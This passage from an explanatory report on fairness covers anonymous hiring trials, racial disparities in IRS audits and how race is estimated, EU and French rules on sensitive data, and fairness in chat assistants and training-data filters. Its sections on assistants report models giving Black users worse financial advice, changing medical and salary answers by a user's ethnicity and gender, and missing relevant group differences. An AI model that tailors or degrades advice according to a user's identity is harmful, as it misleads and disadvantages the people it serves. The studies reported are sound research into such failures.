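In a test of anonymous hiring, Helsinki's city government at first required it for some job titles and not for others. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compares the two groups and finds that anonymity led to more hires of applicants with foreign names. The people hired anonymously stayed in their jobs as long and earned as much as those hired in the usual way, so there was no sign that managers were choosing less suitable workers. The paper also finds that when the city later let managers choose whether to hire anonymously, there was the kind of self-selection that had affected the French trial.

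Announcing that a vacancy would use anonymous hiring also brought in more applications from women, but not from people with foreign-sounding names. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a large online experiment where some participants acted as recruiters for a coding task and others as candidates. Candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the work were more likely to apply when the résumé hid their gender and age. The French trial couldn't have detected this benefit, because Pôle Emploi's agents had chosen the candidates before anyone removed their names.

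Results from other countries vary. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an overview of field experiments in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, concludes that anonymity can remove some barriers for minority applicants but can't prevent every form of discrimination. An employer who wants to discriminate can still do so at the interview.

Anonymity is more likely to work when evaluators can judge the work itself. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment at a major international academic conference, where hiding names removed the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. It also narrowed the score gap between people from higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The scores still predicted which work would later attract citations and appear in journals. Career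 stage and employer are not sensitive attributes, so the experiment doesn't show what anonymity would do for women or ethnic minorities. But a reviewer who can read a whole paper has less need to know about its author than a recruiter who sees only a list of past jobs with an unexplained break between them.

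## Not recording the attribute, and the harm that then goes unmeasured

The French government learned that anonymous résumés hurt minority candidates only because researchers had recorded which candidates belonged to a minority. An organization that keeps no such record can harm a group for years without finding out.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race or use race to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. According to Stanford HAI (2023), the study became possible after a 2021 presidential order told federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity.

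These audits can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Most are letters asking for documents, and the IRS typically holds back a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

### Why a race-blind system audited Black taxpayers more

Most of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low-paid workers that in 2014 was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits of this credit. In Elzayn and colleagues' main calculation, only about a fifth of the overall gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants heavily. At least 70% came from differences in audit rates between Black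 claimants and other claimants.

Even among claimants who had underpaid tax by similar amounts, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. To see what errors people make whether or not they look suspicious, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which the IRS carries out for research. They then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

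| Whom the IRS audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual choices in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Those with the largest wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Those whom a model predicts have the largest wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Those who underpaid the most tax in total | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Those whom a model predicts underpaid the most in total | 0.45% | 1.71% |

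The gap depends mainly on what the IRS looks for. Its main programme for these audits looked for wrongly claimed credits, which often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules. About 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others made an error of this kind. One likely reason is that unmarried couples are more common among Black Americans, and the rules can stop someone from claiming a partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest underpayments come from people who hide enough business income to appear eligible for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

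Looking for wrongly claimed credits is also cheap. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Targeting total underpayment instead would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold, but the extra tax found would more than cover the increase.

Poor data probably widened the gap. With perfect information, a search for wrongly claimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 2 points. Birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack the father's details, which makes a legitimate claim harder to confirm. GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress, also found that the IRS plans audits using past results that don't separate unanswered letters from confirmed errors. The IRS's own research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to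 answer these letters.

The IRS could fix all of these problems without using race to select anyone. Giving a model each taxpayer's race while it searched for wrongly claimed children might have led to even more audits of Black families. The problem in this case was that nobody could check the selection system's results by race, not that the system lacked data on race.

### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised to conduct far fewer mail audits of this credit and similar ones, and said it had already adjusted how its risk scores treat information about where children live. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax watchdog, found that the main division responsible had cut new EITC audits by 53% in a year,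 from 183,607 to 86,521. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model, filled in many missing parental Social Security numbers and planned trials of two further models. One trial would use a model that detects false business expenses to test whether pursuing larger underpayments would narrow the racial gap.

Halving the number of audits should roughly halve the gap in percentage points, even if the IRS chooses cases exactly as before. It would not change how many times more likely a Black claimant is to be audited. To find out whether selection itself had improved, the IRS planned to estimate taxpayers' race, as the researchers had. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no target for reducing the gap. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year. More recently, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fall overwhelmingly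 on people with the highest and lowest incomes.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the Black share of the population and adjusts it for each clue. If that share is 12%, the odds start at 12 to 88. Suppose Black people are four times as likely as others to have the taxpayer's first name, three times as likely to have the surname and twice as likely to live in the neighbourhood. The odds are then multiplied by 24 (4 × 3 × 2) to give 288 to 88, a probability of 77%. This multiplication assumes that the three clues are unrelated within each racial group. They probably aren't, but the researchers found a similar audit gap when they used neighbourhood alone.

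Using these probabilities to measure a gap can introduce a large error. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. If the tax authority audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, it audits 26 people in the first set and 14 in the second. One approach is to count every audit in the first set as 80% Black and 20% not, and every audit in the second as the reverse. This weighted estimate gives audit rates of 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others, a gap of 0.72 points instead of 2, because each group's average includes some of the other group's audits.

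Another approach is to measure how steeply the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. Here the audit rate rises by 1.2 points when that probability rises by 60 points, so going from 0% to 100% would add 2 points, which matches the true gap. But this slope estimate is too high if people with distinctively Black names or addresses face more audits for some other reason, such as poverty. If everyone in the first set had an extra 0.3-point risk of an audit, whatever their race, the true gap would be about 2.2 points, while the slope estimate would be 2.5 and the weighted estimate 0.9.

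In general, let *D* be the true gap, *Y* whether someone faces an audit, *B* whether they are Black and *b* their estimated probability of being Black. Then, in a large enough sample,

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

slope estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*).

E is an average, Var measures spread, and Cov is positive when two things tend to rise together. The covariance in the first line is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. The covariance in the second line is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. When both are positive, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. For the IRS, the estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which correspond to the ratios of 2.9 and 4.7.

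To check that both were positive, the researchers needed some people's actual race, so they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants, but the researchers could not confirm the second condition for people who didn't claim the credit.

The study worked around the IRS's missing data by using records that other organizations had kept. Besides the voter register, it used the census for surnames and neighbourhoods and mortgage applications for first names. If every organization had followed the IRS's practice, nobody could have made the estimate.

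These probabilities are good enough for comparing large groups but poor at identifying individuals. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated 90% or higher chance of being Black, although about 12% of Americans are Black. A transplant centre could not have used such guesses to decide which patients should get their waiting time back. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* adds that disability, sexuality and religion are often missing from data and hard to measure.

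### Methods that promise fairness without the attribute

Some researchers try to make a model fair without knowing or guessing anyone's group. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, did this for software that labels features in photographs of faces. Their method finds another labelled feature, such as sideburns, for which the software's accuracy differs most between people with and without it. It then retrains the software to work well on both. If that feature is correlated with gender or age, the retraining should also help the group that the software had worked badly for.

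On one set of photographs, an ordinary model that predicted whether people had big noses was about 11 percentage points less accurate for young people than for older ones. The new method cut the difference to about 5 points, and a version given people's ages cut it to 4. For detecting stubble, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell only from 27 points to 23. The ordinary model was also a weak baseline, since on at least one task it assigned every face the same label.

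The method may not depend on the correlation. For grey hair, the gender gap fell from 5.9 points to 3.4 even though the feature used in retraining had almost no correlation with gender. Perhaps the retraining just produced a better model. Either way, Majumdar and colleagues needed gender and age labels to find out how well their method worked, and a company without those labels couldn't tell whether its result was like the one for big noses or the one for stubble.

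In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) let software sort people into groups it finds itself and train a separate model for each group. They aim for each model to be at least as accurate for its own group as a single model for everyone or any other group's model would be. They argue that these groups may capture differences better than race or gender does, especially for people who belong to several minorities.

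But these conditions protect the software's groups rather than the groups that discrimination law protects. Suppose one of the software's groups contains 900 men and 100 women, and the group's new model makes 45 fewer mistakes about the men and 10 more about the women. The model passes because the group as a whole is better off, even though the women are worse off. Neither method would have helped the IRS much, because its main problem was the kind of error it had chosen to look for.

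### What the law lets organizations record

In the United States, regulators can check mortgage lenders for discrimination using the race data those lenders must record. The audit of personal loans described earlier had to infer race, because lenders generally may not ask applicants for those loans about it. An exception lets lenders collect this data to test themselves for discrimination, but they have little incentive to do so. Partnership on AI notes that a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it risks legal liability.

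Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, with some exceptions. The ban does not cover sex or age, so a European employer can usually check its treatment of women more easily than its treatment of ethnic minorities. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is difficult to rely on when people may fear being denied a job or a loan if they refuse. Other exceptions cover research, statistics and important public interests, usually under conditions set by law.

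The AI Act's new Article 4a contains the exception for work on bias, which was widened to all AI systems in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions for developers of high-risk systems. Processing sensitive data must be "strictly necessary", and developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit re-use of the sensitive data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

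The words "strictly necessary" were contested. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored the stricter standard. The article allows organizations to use these data but doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Many developers may therefore look for bias before they have to. A system that is fair when first tested may also become unfair as its users change, and because of the deletion rule, its developer would then have to collect the data again.

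France goes further. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers therefore tend to use facts such as nationality and where people or their parents were born, as the résumé trial did. These facts identify the children of immigrants but not their grandchildren. Such data would not identify a Black family that has lived in Lyon for three generations, although an employer could still discriminate against its members.

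### The case against collecting it

The strongest reason not to keep a list of people's religion or ethnicity is that nobody can guarantee who will hold it later. In the occupied Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the Germans find and deport Jews. A change of government can also weaken protections in much less extreme ways. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) argues that taxpayer privacy has eroded and that the agency is becoming politicised. If the IRS had asked every taxpayer's race in 2014, those answers would now depend on the same weakened protections.

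Partnership on AI lists other risks, including wider surveillance, the use of data for purposes people never agreed to, and official categories that misdescribe them. People who distrust an organization may also give false answers or none, which makes its measurements less reliable. And a search for bias can distract from whether a system should exist. The group cites the risk scores used to decide who stays in jail before trial, where most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased. At the IRS, however, measurement led people to question what the audits were for.

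Leaving an attribute off a record protects people more when the attribute is hard to guess from other data. A hostile government with a list of names and addresses can already make a fair guess at many people's ethnicity, so leaving race off a tax form protects them less than it seems to. Sexual orientation is much harder to guess from such a list, and disclosing it can be dangerous. The case for not recording it is therefore stronger, even though leaving it out also makes discrimination against gay people harder to measure.

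### Keeping the data for audits only

A compromise is to collect the attribute but keep it away from anyone who makes decisions. A separate team or an outside body holds the data, links it to a list of decisions and outcomes, and reports only the results for each group. The tax study followed a similar procedure. Treasury economists matched taxpayers to voter records in a walled-off computer system, left out information on voting and party membership, and gave the university researchers anonymised results.

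The separate team may not need data on everyone. Suppose 1,000 Black claimants and 1,000 others, chosen at random, had told a researcher their race. If the true audit rates were 3% for Black claimants and 1% for the others, the researcher would expect about 30 audits in the first group and 10 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A sample of this size would also limit the damage from a leak. But it would be too small to reveal rarer harms or problems in small groups, and people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree.

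An audit can reveal a harm that the organization cannot correct without using the attribute. The IRS could narrow its gap by changing what it looked for. But an audit of the ethnicity-blind diabetes calculator would show that it understates Asian patients' risk, and the doctor using it would still not be allowed to consider their ethnicity.

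## Chat assistants that treat every group alike

Doctors can't enter a patient's ethnicity into an ethnicity-blind calculator, but users can tell a chat assistant whatever they like about themselves. The assistant may still answer without taking those details into account.

Suppose a Muslim woman has an interview at a clothing shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. She asks an assistant whether she will have to take off her hijab. If it replies that the shop can apply its rule to everybody, she may take the hijab off or withdraw her application. But Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's religious practice, so she could ask for an exception, unlike an applicant who just likes baseball caps. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used a question much like this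 one to test difference awareness, a model's ability to recognise when two groups differ in a way that should change the answer.

### How fairness tests reward uniform answers

Most fairness tests for language models swap one group for another and check whether the answer changes. DiscrimEval, a widely used example, presents yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in age, gender or race, and counts any difference in the probability of a "yes" as discrimination. That makes sense for a loan, but the test also includes decisions about going on a date with someone, and there too a model loses points if the person's age or gender affects its answer.

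In 2024, Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Only three required a model to notice a difference and also made clear whether the question was about facts or values. One reason so many benchmarks reward ignoring differences is convenience, since anyone can swap a word and compare the answers without knowing any history or law. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) describes a well-known benchmark that applied each of 16 common stereotypes to every group on its list. It had a sentence saying that women should not work in science and technology, so it also treated "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype.

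These tests can influence how a model behaves. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, and uses benchmarks to choose between versions. If a model loses points whenever its answer changes with the group, the easiest way to score well is to give everyone the same answer. A swap test that replaced the hijab with a baseball cap would penalise an assistant for correctly giving the Muslim applicant different advice.

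This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after this further training and found that it improved their difference awareness. If fairness tests push models towards uniform answers, other parts of the training must outweigh that effect.

### Measuring difference awareness

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half of the questions. Four benchmarks are factual and cover the religious make-up of countries, the over-representation of groups in American occupations, the situations in which US law allows different treatment, and the religious groups with a reasonable claim to asylum. The other four involve values and cover which of two assumptions about people is more harmful, which of two remarks is more harmful, whether a group needs extra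 help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid using a culture's symbols. Whether these value-based differences are justified is a moral question that this report takes up later. The researchers let users leave out any benchmark whose values they reject.

Each question has three possible answers, one for each group and one that treats both groups alike. The table shows invented results for an assistant that rarely distinguishes between groups.

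| Type of question | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is the right answer | *A* = 300 | *B* = 50 | *C* = 650 |
| Equal treatment is the right answer | *D* = 30 | *E* = 20 | *F* = 950 |

The first measure, DiffAware, is the share of real differences that the model gets right:

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*) = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30.

The second, CtxtAware (for "contextual awareness"), checks whether the model draws distinctions only where it should:

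CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*) = 300 / 350 = 0.86.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores a third on each. This assistant does well on CtxtAware because it seldom draws a distinction between groups, although it misses most of the real ones. Suppose its developer tells it to pay more attention to group differences, and *A* rises to 800 while *D* and *E* rise to 400 and 300. DiffAware rises to 0.80, but CtxtAware falls to 0.53 (800 / 1,500). The two scores should be read together, because a model that drew a distinction in every question, and always picked the right group where there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

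Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as evidence that a model can pass the older tests and still miss real differences.

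The scores also depend on the answer key and the wording of the prompt. For asylum, the key treats a religious group as having a reasonable claim if its government severely restricts it in at least two of the 36 ways recorded in a dataset on religious minorities. By this standard, Protestants from Mexico had a better claim in 2014 than Catholics did. An assistant that denied any difference might discourage a Protestant with a real claim. But actual cases depend on what happened to the applicant, so a high score doesn't show that a model gives good asylum advice. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that the DiffAware score of Microsoft's Phi-4 on the asylum questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 across 22 prompt variants.

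### Telling a model to be unbiased

Developers and users often try to prevent discrimination by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Wang and colleagues tried four of these debiasing prompts on three of the larger models in their study. One told the model that it would be illegal to take any protected characteristic into account and that "we could be sued". DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the value-based questions.

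Some factual answers got worse too. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the model's tendency toward fairness made it more likely to grant a claim than to deny both.

The researchers then tried opposite prompts, which told models to consider historical disadvantage or said that fair treatment can mean different treatment. These raised DiffAware on the value-based questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have. General instructions in either direction seem to change how often a model distinguishes between groups, but not to make it much better at doing so only when it should.

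### Do models lack the ability or take a shortcut?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but often replace the hard question of whether the groups differ in a particular case, and what that means for the decision, with the easier question of how to treat everybody the same.

If the difficulty comes from doing both steps at once, separating them should help. The researchers first asked each model to choose between two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, then asked it to answer the original question. They used "liberty" to mean equal treatment and "difference" to mean arrangements that most benefit the least advantaged. They tested ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based benchmarks. They left out the factual benchmarks because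 a model might fail those simply because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

The two-stage prompt had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, and giving it the two principles without separate stages. It also usually beat showing the model two solved examples from the same benchmark. The next table averages the researchers' figures over the ten models. Accuracy in the table covers all questions, including those where equal treatment is right.

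| Benchmark | DiffAware, asked directly | DiffAware, two stages | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 0.33 | 0.52 | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful remarks | 0.24 | 0.53 | 60% | 72% |
| Help entering an occupation | 0.57 | 0.85 | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural symbols | 0.43 | 0.54 | 65% | 64% |

The models improved on the first two benchmarks. On the other two, they identified more of the real differences but made about as many extra mistakes on the equal-treatment questions.

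GPT-5.6-Luna's answers about occupations show the trade-off. When asked directly, it picked the under-represented group in 77% of the questions where that was the right answer, and wrongly picked a group in 56% of the questions where neither needed extra help. With the two-stage prompt, these figures rose to 90% and 86%. When the researchers asked it to reconsider its first answer, they fell to 25% and 9%. (That last pair averages three follow-up messages. Two asked for an unbiased answer and one just repeated the question, so the fall isn't entirely due to debiasing.)

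The two-stage prompt also moved some of the error into the first stage. GPT-5.6-Luna chose "difference" for 97% of the occupation questions and 11% of the cultural symbol questions, although it was the correct choice for half of each. When the researchers supplied the correct choice, the ten models' average accuracy rose to about 77% on occupations and 76% on cultural symbols, but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. This is weak evidence of hidden ability, because the correct choice gives away much of the answer. But it suggests that on some topics the main problem is judging when a difference matters.

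Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven of the models for the units whose activity changed most when they switched the label from "liberty" to "difference". With ordinary prompts, the units linked to equal treatment were more active than the "difference" units in over 70% of cases for six of the seven models, so many models seem to lean towards equal treatment. The units also affect the answers: switching off 100 "difference" units in each layer lowered DiffAware by 14 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for randomly chosen units.

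But the lean isn't universal. When asked the harmful-assumption questions directly, six of the ten models got at most about 1% of the equal-treatment cases right. They nearly always picked one of the people in the question, which is the opposite of the proposed shortcut.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar excess when they asked models only whether a question required recognising real differences between groups. Meta's Llama-3-8B answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, when the correct share was 50.2%. The same kind of model can therefore seem to ignore group differences or to draw distinctions too readily, depending on the task.

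### When the assistant stereotypes the user

An assistant that responds to a user's identity may give worse advice because of it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a small experimental model's answers about saving money to two users, one who said they were white and one who said they were Black. The answer to the white user recommended taking an employer's matching pension contributions and paying off high-interest debt. The answer to the Black user left out both and suggested savings programmes at Black-led churches and charities. It also urged the user to rely on discipline and financial literacy, and cited a suspicious statistic about how much faster Black people who save regularly reach their goals. Both users needed the same basic advice, and it would have been reasonable to mention a useful local programme in addition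 to that advice, but not in place of it.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users revealed their race openly or through indirect clues. The chatbots' replies also obscured the influence of race. A rule that only forbids an assistant to mention race could therefore leave the stereotypes in place and make them harder for users to notice.

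Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether earlier conversation affects a chatbot's advice about medicine, law, government benefits and pay, and its answers to politically charged factual questions. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose backgrounds they knew, and added a question to the end of each. The right answer did not depend on who was asking. For example, a doctor had checked the medical questions, and the benefits questions gave all the facts needed to decide eligibility.

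Both models tested, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in every area. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. Overall, it was more likely to tell Black users to seek medical attention. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones with the same qualifications, and higher salaries for women than for men.

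"Differently" here means a statistically significant difference in the probability of an answer, and with thousands of conversations even a small shift can be significant. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change. People from different groups may have talked about different subjects, which could explain part of the effect. The study is good evidence that a user's past conversation can influence advice that should stay the same, but weaker evidence of how often this would change what a user is told.

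Stereotyping can also affect how an assistant gives advice. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared medical answers written for different patient profiles. Those for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the hardest to read in every medical category, followed closely by those for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, which also described problems as less urgent. A patient could receive correct information and still fail to act on it because the answer was too long or complicated.

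### Training for both kinds of question

The swap test works well for questions like the one about savings, so Demir and colleagues tried to apply it only to suitable questions. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). An AI model labelled each pair under a policy written with experts. The two answers should match for 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and differ for 379, such as requests for notable female or male film-makers. For the other 466, the answers could either match or differ.

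The researchers first trained a small model in the usual way, by rewarding answers that a separate scoring model rated as helpful. The answers became more helpful but also differed more between groups. The scoring model was part of the cause. It favoured answers written for the group in the prompt, which taught the small model to tailor its answers even when the group was irrelevant. It also scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person (in 69% of comparisons) or a man rather than a woman (in 74%), but this preference doesn't affect training, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

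Their most successful correction takes the answers written for a man and for a woman, changes the pronouns so that both seem to be for the same person, and penalises the model if one set scores higher. The researchers applied it only to pairs where the answers should match. Three AI judges rated the resulting answers as more even-handed than those from ordinary training, and they also preferred the corrected model's answers where the answers should differ. However, the corrected model correctly answered fewer of the difference questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks than the model with ordinary training did. This is the most direct evidence that training a model to treat groups alike can make it miss real differences, even when the developer tries to limit the training to suitable cases. The judges agreed only moderately. The model was also small (4 billion parameters), so a larger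 one might better learn when answers should differ.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to recognise when a group difference matters by having it imitate a stronger model's explanations of why one did or didn't. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 69%, and nearly all of the gain came on questions where equal treatment was right. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 40% to 78%, partly because the model refused less often.

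But training made some explanations more harmful, even though it improved the decisions. One question was whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model's answer, that only qualifications should count, was wrong. After the first round of training, the model gave the correct answer, that the diocese may, but its explanation included the claim that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". The researchers found 435 explanations, about a quarter of the test set, that were more harmful than the original model's. They then trained the model on safer versions, which cut the number to 119. They used the same test questions for this training, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

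For some questions, an assistant can explain how the answer depends on who the user is, so that it doesn't have to judge this itself. It could tell anyone who asks about the shop's headwear rule that the shop may ban hats but must try to accommodate religious dress. The Muslim applicant would get the information she needs without disclosing her religion, and the answer would pass a swap test because it would be the same for everyone. This works when one or two characteristics matter, but a medical answer that listed every relevant difference in risk by age, sex and ancestry would be too long to be useful.

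## Filters and refusals that remove the subject

An assistant can explain the rules on religious dress only if its training data include text about religion and its developer lets it discuss the subject. Developers sometimes remove a subject altogether, usually to prevent abuse. They can do this when they select the training data, train the model to avoid offensive language, limit what it may say about a photograph, or decide which questions it should refuse. Social media companies can have a similar effect by limiting who sees a post or an advertisement.

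### Blocklists in training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which include a lot of pornography and abuse. An easy way to remove it is a blocklist, a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of a blocklist on C4, a dataset of web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train several early language models.

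The blocklist came from a search engine, where it kept rude words out of the suggested searches. It included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, and the filter deleted any page that contained even one listed word. This removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were therefore about three times as long on average as the rest, probably in part because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. The filter would probably delete a detailed guide to sexual health but keep a short insult that contained no listed word.

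Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual categories. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of deleted pages, most of those that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" were sexual or offensive, but 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were not. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships or marriage.

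The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. This may be partly because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence. After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages. Restoring the deleted pages would have raised its share only to about 0.11%, so the blocklist was not the main reason it was so rare. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have missed some dialect writing on longer web pages.

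The deletions are well documented, but their effect on users is less certain. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on the filtered data will work badly for the groups whose text is missing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models with and without the deleted pages.

Later work found a smaller effect that depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded how many each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans.

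| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText, a classifier for toxic language | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, another such classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed almost twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men, but a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same sex. This is consistent with the finding about dialects, because a page can mention a famous Black politician without being in African American English. Some of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, and women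 may not lose anything when a model is trained on less of that material.

The Reddit filter, which is meant to select good writing, removed more mentions of men. It was also ineffective against abuse, discarding 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those the other filters flagged as harmful.

It is hard to tell whether current models have these problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention any filter for harmful text. They also cite research in which models trained without abusive text became worse at recognising abuse. If a website used such a model as a moderator, minorities could be less protected.

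### Making a trained model less offensive

Developers can also try to remove offensive language after a model has learned it, which researchers call detoxification. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). For three of the methods, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

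One method, which uses a classifier to steer the model away from toxic language, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification with another method, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Strong detoxification raised that ratio to almost 400. Settings that strong can ruin a model's predictions in general, so the first comparison is a better guide to the harm in ordinary use.

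Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge how the models continued 100 half-finished tweets. All four detoxification methods made the model less offensive. But the continuations were worse when the tweet was in African American English, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

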